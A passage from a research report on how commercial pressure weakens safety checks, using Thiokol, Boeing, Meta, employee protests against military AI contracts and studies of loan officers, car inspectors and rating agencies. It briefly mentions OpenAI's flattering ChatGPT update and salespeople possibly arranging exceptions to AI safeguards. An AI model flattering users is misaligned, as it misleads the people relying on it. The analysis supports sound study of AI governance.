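| OpenAI and Google, February 2026 | Refuse two military uses | Nearly 900 | Up to $200 million each | OpenAI signed, then amended its contract | Less than a year old |
| Google, April 2026 | Refuse classified work | About 600, later 1,000 | Up to $200 million | Signed | In force in October 2026 |

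The number of signatures does not predict the result very well, partly because companies differ in size. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees in spring 2018 and about 190,000 at the end of 2025. About 3.5% of staff therefore signed the Maven letter, and about 0.5% signed the 2026 letter on classified work.

Research has done little more than compare well-known cases. *Activism by the AI Community* counted Maven and Google's withdrawal from JEDI among the successes, and found the results of protests over immigration contracts less clear. It attributed the successes to AI researchers' shared culture and the bargaining power their scarce skills give them. This explanation is reasonable, but the survey predates most of the failures in the table, and a success rate can't be estimated from a list of prominent protests. Researchers would also need to include petitions that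 managers quietly ignored, and similar contracts that nobody protested, since companies sometimes drop customers for ordinary business reasons.

### What gives employees leverage

Employees with scarce skills have more leverage because a company can't quickly replace a leading researcher. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that managers worry about people leaving and have avoided layoffs for years. But the threat of quitting works only if enough people would leave together. Turner, Kirsch and Liguori left over several months, which gave DeepMind time to adapt.

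Contract size does not explain why Google gave way over Maven but not over the 2026 agreement. A contract is cheaper to give up when it is a smaller share of revenue. Even the $250 million a year that the sales team expected from Maven was less than 0.2% of Alphabet's 2018 revenue. The 2026 agreement, worth at most $200 million, was about 0.05% of its 2025 revenue.

Future business and the consequences of refusing probably explain more. Google sold much more to the Pentagon in 2026 than in 2018. It had also just seen the government punish Anthropic for rejecting similar terms, so it could fear losing many customers, not only the one it had risked losing in 2018. OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to such terms, so Google could say that its refusal would not keep AI out of classified work.

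Google also made it harder for employees to organise. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She added that layoffs had weakened employees' position. Automation could weaken it further if managers come to believe that AI can replace engineers.

Press attention can make up for a small number of protesters, as it did at Microsoft, but reporters need to know what the customer is doing. That is much harder to find out with classified military work, where even the supplier may not see the prompts. Employees who oppose such a contract usually have to argue about its wording and possible future uses, and executives can dismiss those arguments more easily than evidence of a broken rule.

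Even a successful protest may do little for the people it is meant to protect, because the customer can switch suppliers. Another supplier took over Maven, and Israel's defence ministry reportedly planned to move its data elsewhere. A protest at one company can still delay a project or raise its cost, especially if rivals offer a worse product. But employees who want to stop a use altogether need several suppliers to refuse, which "We Will Not Be Divided" aimed to achieve.

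### Should employees have a say over lawful customers?

Critics object that employees should not decide which lawful customers a company serves. Employees are not elected or accountable to shareholders for lost revenue, and the few who sign a letter may not represent their colleagues, let alone the public. Hospitals and government agencies also need to know that a supplier will not withdraw because of bad publicity. If employees could block sales to the Pentagon, they could block sales to an oil company, a church or a political party on the same principle.

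This is a good argument against giving employees the final decision, but few of these protesters had that power. They petitioned executives, who could refuse and usually did. A company also has no general duty to serve everyone whose business is legal. Smith told Microsoft's employees that it was "not a government or a country" and, like every company, decided what to offer its customers. Salespeople are unelected too, and the Maven emails show how strongly one can argue for a customer, so executives who hear only from sales will get a one-sided account of the deal.

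Employees may also know things that customers and executives do not, such as how often a model makes mistakes. Executives should give more weight to a warning based on that knowledge than to a researcher's opinion of American foreign policy, on which the researcher has no special expertise. Many of the 2026 objections mixed the two, which made them easier to dismiss as politics.

In 2018, two Google employees who opposed Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, wrote that relying on individual employees to fight each dubious project amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Employees have to discover each project, organise and attract attention every time, while the company can keep proposing new ones. A permanent review before signing would avoid this if the reviewers had the power to reject contracts.

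DeepMind's employees in London want a narrower power, the right to refuse to work on certain projects. Google could still accept the customer and assign other people unless most of the necessary specialists refused. On 12 November 2026, two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British body that settles disputes between employers and unions, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The unions would represent about 1,000 employees, or 1,200 by Steinhorn's count.

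Google DeepMind says it respects employees' right to choose and has acted in good faith. Employees say it also argues that a union could negotiate over matters such as hours and holidays but not over contracts or technologies. British law partly supports that argument, because the compulsory procedure covers only pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to more. So Google could refuse to negotiate about the Pentagon even if the unions win the ballot.

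## How did customer pressure shape safety decisions at Thiokol, Boeing and Meta?

Employees who protest against a contract seldom know what their managers and the customer said to each other. Official inquiries and leaked documents have revealed much more about Thiokol, Boeing and Meta, enough to find roughly where a commercial interest led to a technical decision in each case.

### The evening before the Challenger launch

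Morton Thiokol built the solid rocket motors that lifted NASA's space shuttle. Each motor came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints to keep hot gas from escaping. On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. NASA planned to launch the shuttle Challenger the next morning. The engineers feared that cold, hard O-rings would seal too slowly. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared sealing a joint with a cold O-ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

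The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, reconstructed the evening from testimony. At 8.45 p.m. the engineers began a conference call with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed Thiokol's contract. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch either.

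Marshall's managers objected, and George Hardy said he was "appalled". Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, argued that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. He later accepted that he might have said the new rule could delay the launch until April. But Hardy said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so Thiokol could have stopped the flight by repeating that advice.

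Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion in Utah lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague again argued against the launch, using a sketch of the joint and photographs of soot from earlier flights. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then said they had to make a management decision. According to Boisjoly, he asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that Thiokol recommended launching. The next morning a joint in the right-hand motor failed, and all seven people on board died.

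The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol had a lot of business at stake. *Changes to the Solid Rocket Motor Contract* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, notes that NASA and Thiokol were negotiating another production contract at the time. It would have covered 120 to 180 motors, compared with 46 in the previous purchase. When NASA considered suing Thiokol after the accident, it had to take into account that the company might claim "economic duress".

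No witness in the Commission's account of the evening describes anyone mentioning the new contract, so the Commission inferred the motive. Mason testified that Marshall's remarks made little difference to him, and he and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the engineering. The data were also ambiguous, because soot had passed an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol also had a financial reason for caution, since NASA could cut its fee by $10 million if a defective motor destroyed a shuttle. The inference is still plausible, because Boisjoly recalled that no engineer spoke in favour of launching before or after the private discussion.

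Lund's explanation shows more clearly how the pressure worked. Marshall normally required Thiokol to prove that a motor was ready, but Lund testified that this was reversed that evening: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Nobody could prove it, and Boisjoly, who had been asking for better data on cold O-rings since October, could not quantify the danger. Reversing the burden of proof turned the missing data from a reason to wait into a reason to launch, and Thiokol's engineering judgement came to follow its customer's wish.

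Marshall's managers never told the senior NASA officials who approved the launch that Thiokol had objected. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that NASA would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. By giving way, Thiokol pleased a few of its customer's managers but deprived their superiors of a warning they would have wanted.

The prospect of losing a contract can also improve safety. GAO argued in 1986 that a sole supplier, as Thiokol was, may have little incentive to fix quality and safety problems because the government cannot easily buy elsewhere. But whether the threat of losing a contract improves safety depends on what the customer's representatives want, and on the evening before the Challenger launch, NASA's representatives wanted to launch. Thiokol kept NASA's business after the accident. It accepted a $10 million cut in its fee on condition that NASA did not formally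 hold it responsible, and it redesigned the joints without profit.

### Boeing's promise to Southwest Airlines

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS activated when it shouldn't have and pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, traces part of the problem to a promise about pilot training.

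Airlines that flew the previous model, the 737 NG, wanted to move their pilots to the MAX cheaply. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides how much training such a change requires. Level B training consists of computer-based lessons without a flight simulator. Simulators were expensive and scarce. In January 2020, Southwest had three for the MAX and almost 10,000 pilots.

In December 2011 Boeing agreed to pay Southwest $1 million for every MAX it delivered if the airline's pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably, for any reason. If the FAA required simulator sessions or more than ten hours of training, Boeing would also repay Southwest's direct training costs beyond ten hours. The committee calculated that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. That total appears to include 115 aircraft that Southwest had only an option to buy. For the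 280 it had received or firmly ordered, the penalty would have been $280 million.

By September 2013, Mark Forkner, a senior technical pilot at Boeing, was listing a limit of Level B training among the "Ground Rules" for the MAX. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that this limit was "a design objective". The objective was one reason Boeing left out a synthetic airspeed indicator, a safety feature that might have led to a simulator requirement. Another was the indicator's cost.

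The training objective also affected what Boeing told the regulator. After a meeting in 2013, an employee warned that emphasising MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. Boeing described it to the FAA as an addition to an existing system. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic", but Boeing did not tell the FAA this. In March 2016, Boeing redesigned MCAS to have much more control over the aircraft. The FAA officials who set the training requirements did not learn of the change until after the first crash.

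Boeing turned the sales promise into a safety decision when it made Level B training a ground rule, about three years before the FAA finished the flight tests that were supposed to determine what training pilots needed. After that, an engineer who proposed a feature that needed simulator practice was also challenging the programme's business plan. Forkner wrote in 2014 that he would be blamed if Boeing lost Level B. A year later he called failing to get it for one warning system "a planet-killer for the MAX".

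Boeing announced in July 2014 that pilots would not need a simulator. In 2015 FAA staff in Seattle questioned Boeing's training plan, listing six systems, not including MCAS, that might require more training than Boeing wanted. They approved Level B training in August 2016, satisfied that Boeing had dealt with their concerns.

Some airlines wanted more training than the FAA required. In June 2017 Forkner complained to a colleague that Lion Air, the Indonesian airline whose MAX was later the first to crash, might need a simulator to fly the aircraft. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, he talked one unnamed customer out of such a requirement shortly after the MAX was certified. Here the customer asked for a precaution that conflicted with Boeing's commercial interest.

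Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, told the committee that they took no part in the Southwest negotiations and were largely unaware of the contract. They defended Level B on safety grounds, arguing that a pilot who flies an NG in the morning and a MAX in the afternoon is less likely to make a mistake if both handle the same way. That is a good reason to make the aircraft similar, but it doesn't explain why Boeing discouraged airlines from training pilots on the remaining differences.

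If they remembered correctly, they did not know about the contract, which suggests that Southwest's penalty was not the main cause. Boeing had made the same promise to other airlines. A senior employee wrote in 2014 that "all our customers" had heard that the MAX would need no more than Level B training. Boeing would probably have pursued that goal without the penalty. The Southwest clause still shows how much Boeing was prepared to risk on a regulator's decision that was years away.

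Boeing employs authorised representatives, who check parts of an aircraft's design on the FAA's behalf. The company surveyed them in November 2016, at the height of the MAX certification work, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. The results included several findings about undue influence, and the committee wrote that many employees who designed and certified the aircraft had experienced such pressure. A survey like this can show that people felt pressure, but not that a particular airline's contract caused it.

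In January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot.

### Meta's limit on lost revenue

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, earns almost all its money from advertisers, while its users mostly pay nothing. When an advertiser defrauds a user, Meta has to act against a paying customer to protect that user. In November 2025 the journalist Jeff Horwitz described internal Meta documents in an article republished in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods.

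According to a document from February 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of that year. The manager overseeing the work wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Meta's revenue in those six months was $90 billion, so the limit was about $135 million. That was less than 4% of the $3.5 billion that Meta, in another document, said it made every six months from scam ads with higher legal risk.

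Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and said the documents gave a selective view. Meta did not supply a corrected figure. The manager's message suggests that the team believed it had to stay below the 0.15%, which makes the distinction between a projection and a limit less important.

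Meta had a legitimate reason to limit mistakes, because an honest shop loses sales when a filter blocks its ads. But a limit designed for that purpose would count only revenue from honest advertisers. Meta's limit also counted revenue from real scams, so each fraudster the team caught left it less room to catch the next. The commercial target shaped safety decisions because it applied to the people who chose which advertisers to stop.

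According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95% probability that they were committing fraud. If the systems accurately gave 100 advertisers a 90% probability, about 90 would be frauds, but Meta would ban none of the 100. Meta instead charged such advertisers more in its ad auctions. Stone said the higher prices were meant to make these advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. The higher prices may therefore have reduced fraud, although Meta also earned more from each suspicious ad it sold.

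Meta was more lenient with large advertisers. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight reports of financial fraud, according to one document, while some "High Value Accounts" accumulated more than 500 strikes without being shut down.

Reuters reported that Meta relied on advertising agencies in China that earned a roughly 10% commission on the ads they placed. Meta also left many of the agencies' suspicious ads running until an employee could review them. In the second half of 2024, a special team reduced the share of Meta's Chinese revenue that came from banned ads from 19% to 9%. After Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, gave his views on the company's strategy, Meta paused the team's work and then disbanded the team. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against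 scams worldwide.

The most direct evidence that commercial staff influenced enforcement comes from May 2025. Employees had found 800 accounts that produced $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, mostly through protected agencies. One asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, and another answered that "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing a small group of accounts worth $2.8 million a month, but first wanted to check that colleagues responsible for advertising growth would not object. Stone said these numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

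### Similar decisions at AI companies

The Meta case already involves AI. OECD's *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025), an entry in a public database, lists it as an AI incident because automated systems assess the risk of each ad. All three cases resemble decisions about AI models, though none matches exactly.

| Company | Commercial interest | Decision affected | Closest AI case |
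|---|---|---|---|
| Thiokol | A new contract with NASA | Whether to advise against a launch | OpenAI's flattery update, April 2025 |
| Boeing | A promise of training without simulators | Which features to include and what to tell the regulator | Anthropic's promises not to store customers' data |
| Meta | Revenue from suspicious advertisers | How much evidence to require before a ban | Anthropic's revenue from customers who break its rules |

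Before the flattery update, OpenAI's testers were in much the same position as Boisjoly, because they had only impressions of a problem while the user figures were favourable. Unlike Thiokol, which had a single powerful customer in NASA, OpenAI had no particular client to please. In both cases, people who could not measure a problem lost the argument to people who had numbers or a record of past success.

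Boeing let its promise constrain the design, whereas Anthropic's 30-day storage rule initially overrode its promises to some customers. Anthropic only later made exemptions. No known AI contract contains a penalty like the one in Southwest's contract with Boeing, such as a refund if a new safeguard slows the customer's work. But most of these contracts are secret, so such terms could exist.

The closest published AI equivalent to Meta's 10% is the 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue that came from customers it had identified as breaking its rules, though some of those breaches may harm nobody. There is no evidence that Anthropic gave its enforcement staff a revenue limit. The company could increase confidence in its enforcement by stating that it has no such limit.

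An AI company also has to choose a threshold when it filters dangerous questions. If it blocks every biology question with at least a 10% chance of being dangerous, it will frustrate many researchers. If it blocks only those with at least a 95% chance, it will answer many questions that are probably harmful. The right number is debatable, but it should depend on the damage a wrong answer could do. Meta's low tolerance for mistaken bans would be much harder to defend if the potential harm were a biological weapon.

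### Regulation, accidents and withdrawal

Boeing could not sell the MAX for passenger service until the FAA certified it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, company leaders approve new models, and the US government has intervened only in particular cases. An AI company under customer pressure therefore has fewer outsiders to convince before it launches. The MAX also shows that a regulator offers limited protection if the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking and the company withholds test results.

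A large enough penalty can change the commercial calculation. Taiwan told Meta it would fine the company $180,000 for every scam ad from an advertiser whose identity Meta had not checked. Meta's staff calculated that the fines could exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied. Elsewhere, it chose not to verify every advertiser, which it expected would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of revenue. But when Meta blocked unverified ads in Taiwan, its system showed more of them in other countries. An AI rule that covers one market could have the same weakness if a company can supply the restricted service elsewhere.

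Aviation also has the advantage that nobody can overlook a crash. Investigators know the aircraft, the time and the victims, so they can look for a cause. But people may still misread the first accident. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA tended to blame the pilots, and the FAA grounded the MAX only after the second crash. Before Challenger, NASA had seen damaged O-rings on several flights, but the booster managers did not log the damage as an anomaly. Mulloy waived a launch restriction for six flights in a row, and each safe return made the next waiver easier to justify.

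Harm from AI is often more like fraud on Facebook, where the victims are scattered and may never learn what happened. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. The reporters who found mental health crises among ChatGPT users did not tie every case to one version of the model. A thief who uses an AI model through a stolen company account may leave even less evidence. AI companies can test a model in thousands of dangerous situations without hurting anyone, which is an advantage over aircraft makers. These tests help find faults the testers think to look for, but rare or well-hidden misuse may not show up in either tests or complaints.

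NASA could not call Challenger back once the motors had ignited. Airlines could ground the MAX, but Southwest alone had to park 34 aircraft. OpenAI could replace the flattering version of ChatGPT within days. It is therefore more reasonable to launch an AI model than a rocket while some doubts remain, provided that people will notice any fault quickly, before it does much damage. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that helps someone build a weapon, or to one whose files the developer has published, since others can keep copies. It also didn't apply to the version of Claude that the Pentagon used, because Anthropic could not switch it off.

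Withdrawing a product or service can be commercially difficult even when it is technically easy, as OpenAI found when it removed GPT-4o. Meta could close an advertiser's account without recalling any product, yet its staff kept some accounts open because they brought in money. More than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers, broke the rules on deceptive practices. Meta at first responded by charging the company more for ads, and cut ties only later.

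## What do experiments and large datasets show about pay and lenient reviews?

Investigators and journalists examined Thiokol, Boeing and Meta because something had gone wrong, so those cases can't show how often commercial pressure makes reviewers more lenient, or by how much. Economists have measured this among loan officers, car inspectors, pollution auditors and credit rating agencies. They also have a theory of why rewarding people for sales can weaken their other work.

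### Why a reward for selling can weaken checks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but capture little of pupils' curiosity or creative thinking. A bonus for scores gives teachers a reason to spend more time on basic skills and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which may leave pupils worse off.

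The same reasoning applies to someone who both sells a product and checks that it is safe to sell. In an invented example, an account manager has 40 hours a week to divide between selling an AI model and checking what customers plan to do with it. Each hour of selling earns the company $500 in profit. Each of the first 10 hours of checking prevents $1,500 of harm on average, and further checking prevents nothing.

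An employee on a fixed salary earns the same whether she checks or sells, so she follows instructions to check for 10 hours. The company then offers her a commission of 5% of profit, which comes to $25 for each hour of selling. She now loses $25 in commission for each hour she spends checking, so she stops checking.

| Pay (invented example) | Selling | Checking | Profit | Harm prevented | Total value |
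|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 30 hours | 10 hours | $15,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Commission | 40 hours | None | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Commission, with longer hours | 50 hours | None | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 |

Profit rises by at least a third, but the sales figures don't include the harm she no longer prevents. Her conscience could change the result. If she would give up $40 to do an hour of checking properly, she keeps doing so under a 5% commission, worth $25 an hour, but stops under a 10% commission, worth $50 an hour.

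Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out how large the commission should be when an employer can measure one task and not the other. For an employee who does some of both, the best commission is proportional to:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value of a little more selling and B₂ the value of a little more checking. C₁₂ is how much harder extra checking becomes when the employee sells more, and C₂₂ is how much harder extra checking becomes when she checks more. In the example both tasks are equally tiring, so C₁₂ / C₂₂ equals 1. As long as she checks for less than 10 hours, the expression is $500 − $1,500, which is negative, so any commission is too much. But if sales calls made checking easier, because she learned what customers want the model for, C₁₂ would be negative and a larger commission would make sense. The full formula also lowers the commission when sales depend heavily on luck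 and the employee dislikes risk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best commission is zero when a job includes an unmeasured task so important that neglecting it makes the rest of the work worthless, assuming people will do a fair amount of work without a bonus. Most AI sales jobs don't fit this description, because a careless check on an ordinary customer rarely cancels the value of the sale, though it might if it let the wrong buyer get a highly capable biology model.

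The theory also suggests giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the other tasks to someone else. AI companies partly do this when they have separate reviewers decide on deals and exceptions. At Microsoft, the separation is incomplete because reviewers depend on sellers and engineers to notice and report risky projects.

### Loan officers paid by volume

A loan officer who approves a doubtful application brings in business immediately, and the losses come later. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied what happened when a large American bank began to pay some of its officers for volume. Until 2005, the officers in its New England division earned a fixed salary for judging small-business loans. Competitors were paying by performance, so the bank tried it with about half of these officers. It cut their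 salaries by 20% and added a bonus based half on the dollar amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on speed.

The bank hoped that officers would look for new customers. Over two years, with more than 130 officers and 30,000 applications, the researchers found no increase in the number or quality of applications. Officers on the new scheme approved more of the applications they already had. The number of loans rose by 31% and the average loan size by 15%. These officers' borrowers got more than they had asked for in 17.4% of cases, compared with about 3.5% for other borrowers.

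Defaults rose by 24%. In the simple averages, 5.2% of loans under the new scheme were at least 90 days late within a year, compared with 4.2% of other loans. The extra bad loans looked no riskier on paper. Loan officers had always combined credit scores with what they learned from interviewing the owner and asking about the business. Under the new scheme, they gave the scores nearly twice as much weight as before and their own risk ratings about a third as much. They seem to have ignored doubts that only they knew about.

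The bank had two safeguards against this. An officer lost the bonus if later reviewers found more than 5% of approvals unsatisfactory, and each decision went to a local committee that included the branch manager, whose career depended on the loans' success. Neither prevented the rise in defaults, probably because the reviewers and the manager both relied on the officer to report unfavourable impressions, which never reached the file.

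The trial involved real money at a real bank, but officers weren't assigned at random. They joined if their personnel records were in one of two computer systems left over from a merger. Agarwal and Ben-David found no significant differences between the groups in applications or decisions in the year before the trial, which makes the comparison fairly convincing. The bonus and the new duty to find customers began together, so their effects can't be fully separated. The trial also covered only one bank, during a credit boom.

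In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper solved the assignment problem with an experiment. They recruited 206 loan officers from Indian banks, who made about 14,000 decisions on real applications that a lender had already processed. The researchers knew which borrowers had repaid, so they could pay the officers for their results immediately. In each session, they gave an officer six files and usually a new, randomly chosen pay scheme.

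Loan officers who earned a bonus for every approval made more loans of lower quality. Profit per loan fell by up to 5% of the median loan size, or roughly $320 on a loan of about $6,400. When the researchers rewarded good loans and penalised defaults, officers examined the files more carefully and profit per loan rose by up to 3.5%. Both changes in profit are relative to a milder scheme that paid officers for loans that performed and for applications they declined.

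The officers also scored each applicant's credit risk. The researchers told them that the scores would not affect their pay or be reviewed by anyone. Officers with a bonus for approvals still scored applicants as safer, by up to 0.3 standard deviations, whatever the true quality of the loan. Perhaps they persuaded themselves that the applicants were safer, or wanted the score to match the decision. In either case, a manager who used the scores to check whether the bonus was causing bad loans would have found the portfolio safer than it was.

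The bonus in the experiment rewarded officers for giving one of the two possible answers. It did not draw their time away from checking, because they had no customers to find and nothing to sell. The theory of competing tasks leaves out this effect. An AI company could therefore free its reviewers from all sales duties and still make them lenient if their pay rose with the number of launches or deals they approved.

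Officers paid by volume still used some judgement. An officer who cared only about the pay would have approved every file without reading it, but they didn't. Cole and colleagues attribute this to concern for reputation and career. Such concerns are probably stronger in a real bank than in a laboratory, so the experiment may overstate the harm. Delaying the reward by three months reduced the damage from approval bonuses, but it also weakened the good incentives, cutting officers' effort by 5% to 14%.

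Both lending studies, one in a working American bank and the other in a laboratory in India, found that paying staff by loan volume leads to more loans and worse ones. Their agreement in different settings gives more confidence in the result than a second study of the same bank would have.

A bank may pay loan officers by volume even if it understands the risk. In a theoretical model, Heider and Inderst (2012) show that stronger competition makes it more important to find borrowers and harder to get honest information from the people who find them. The bank's best response can be to lower its standards, rely only on figures it can verify, and turn its loan officers into salespeople on steep commission. Changing the pay plan alone would then leave the bank under the same competitive pressure to lend too much.

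### Quarter-end deals in business software

Sales staff at AI companies resemble software salespeople more than loan officers. *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) studied a leading seller of business software that paid an accelerating commission, a percentage that rises as a salesperson sells more in a quarter. Managerial Econ's *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2019), a blog post about the research, gives a typical schedule: 2% for sales of $100,000, 5% for $500,000, 8% for $1 million and up to 25% for $8 million.

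Suppose the rate applies to everything sold in the quarter. Two $500,000 deals earn the salesperson a total of $50,000 if they close in separate quarters, but $80,000 if they close in the same one. The salesperson therefore has a reason to offer one customer a discount to sign sooner, and the employer pays for most of that discount. Larkin found that salespeople accepted significantly lower prices in the quarters when closing a deal helped them most, and that the mispricing cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue.

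A reader with 25 years in business software, commenting on The Baseline Scenario's *The Cost of Comp Plans* (2014), thought that quarter-end discounts came mainly from managers pressing staff to close every possible deal, rather than from commission. That is one person's experience, but managers' own targets do affect how they treat their staff. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used pay records from 244 firms to study sales managers who were close to meeting a quota. These managers had a personal incentive to keep weak salespeople and lower their targets. Benson estimated that this incentive explained 13% to 15% of such decisions about poor performers.

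If the pressure comes from managers with a quarterly revenue goal, as the reader suggests, it could exist even at OpenAI, whose sales team had no quotas or commission in early 2024. Larkin measured discounts, not safety. A salesperson who can't lower the price any more might instead offer to help the customer get an exception from a safeguard, but no one has measured how often this happens. A finance department also sees a discount as soon as it receives the contract, whereas the cost of a weaker safeguard may never appear in the accounts.

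### Inspectors whose customers can go elsewhere

In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the price of a test, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can compete for customers only by other means, such as passing their cars. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to come back the next year, and a regular customer may spend thousands of dollars on repairs.

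*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Overall, 93% of cars passed. The pass rate rose by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points for each additional rival within 0.2 miles (about 320 metres), depending on which other factors the analysis controlled for. At the lower figure, one more rival leads a garage to pass about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect.

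The number of rivals isn't random, and garages in busy districts might test healthier cars or do better repairs. The researchers therefore looked for places where competition should make no difference:

- Some garages test only the vehicles of their own organisation, such as a police department, and can't lose customers. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.
- Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch garages. Competition had no clear effect on their results.
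- A mechanic can erase a car's stored faults before the test, but the car's computer then reports some of its self-checks as incomplete. New York allowed two incomplete checks on cars up to model year 2000 and only one on newer cars, so the trick worked better on older ones. Competition raised the pass rate of the older cars and hardly affected the newer ones.

Together, these comparisons make cheating the most likely explanation, though the researchers never saw a mechanic cheat. The results for newer cars also suggest that competition does less damage when a test is hard to manipulate.

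New garages, which had few regular customers and often closed within two years, reacted about four times as strongly to each rival as established garages did. A young AI company trying to take customers from OpenAI or Anthropic might be similarly tempted.

Garages paid their inspectors almost entirely by the hour. Bennett and colleagues also cite earlier research in which inspectors who changed jobs adopted the pass rate of their new garage. Leniency was therefore mainly the garage's decision, and abolishing commission would not have helped. This is the clearest statistical evidence that competition for customers can weaken a check even without sales-based pay.

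Competition doesn't always have this effect. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023), a theoretical paper, shows that a market of many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the wrongdoing provokes an emotional reaction. Most employees would be horrified to help someone build a weapon but would feel little about passing a car that pollutes slightly too much, so the evidence from garages may be a better guide to small exceptions than to catastrophic ones.

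### Rating agencies and their largest clients

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the issuer of the debt usually pays for the rating. An issuer that dislikes one agency's rating can take its next deal to another. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, tested whether Moody's, S&P and Fitch favoured their best clients. The study covered securities sold between 1999 and 2011 that were backed by mortgages and other loans. Its data consisted of 1,404 pairs, each matching a deal with an agency that rated it.

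Large issuers might deserve better ratings because they are more competent. The researchers therefore compared how different agencies treated the same issuer. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76% more of this business than it gave Fitch. The researchers also accounted for guarantees, late payments on the underlying loans and other signs of risk.

They converted each deal's ratings into the extra interest investors would typically demand for them. The average was 10 basis points (0.10 percentage points). When an issuer gave an agency about four times as much business (one standard deviation), this figure fell by 41%, or about 4 basis points. On the median deal of $1.18 billion, that would save the issuer roughly $470,000 a year if investors trusted the rating. The advantage was larger for complicated deals, which outsiders find harder to check, and during the boom of 2004 to 2006.

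The study can't rule out that some of the link arose because issuers gave more work to agencies that honestly took a favourable view of their deals. But this would not easily explain why the advantage grew with complexity. That pattern fits better with agencies doing favours where they were least likely to be caught.

Efing and Hau also quote the US Justice Department's lawsuit against S&P, which described an internal memorandum from 2004. According to the memorandum, analysts discussing rating criteria should seek "client information and feedback" from S&P's "Client Value Managers", who were responsible for the commercial relationship with clients. This gave commercial staff a formal role in setting the criteria, though the memorandum doesn't show which ones changed as a result. No AI company is known to have given commercial staff such a role in setting its safety framework.

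*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises Griffin and Tang's comparison of two teams within a single rating agency. Griffin and Tang found that the surveillance team, which monitored existing ratings, judged complex debt more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued ratings. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. So people with the same employer and brand can reach different conclusions depending on how closely their work is tied to sales.

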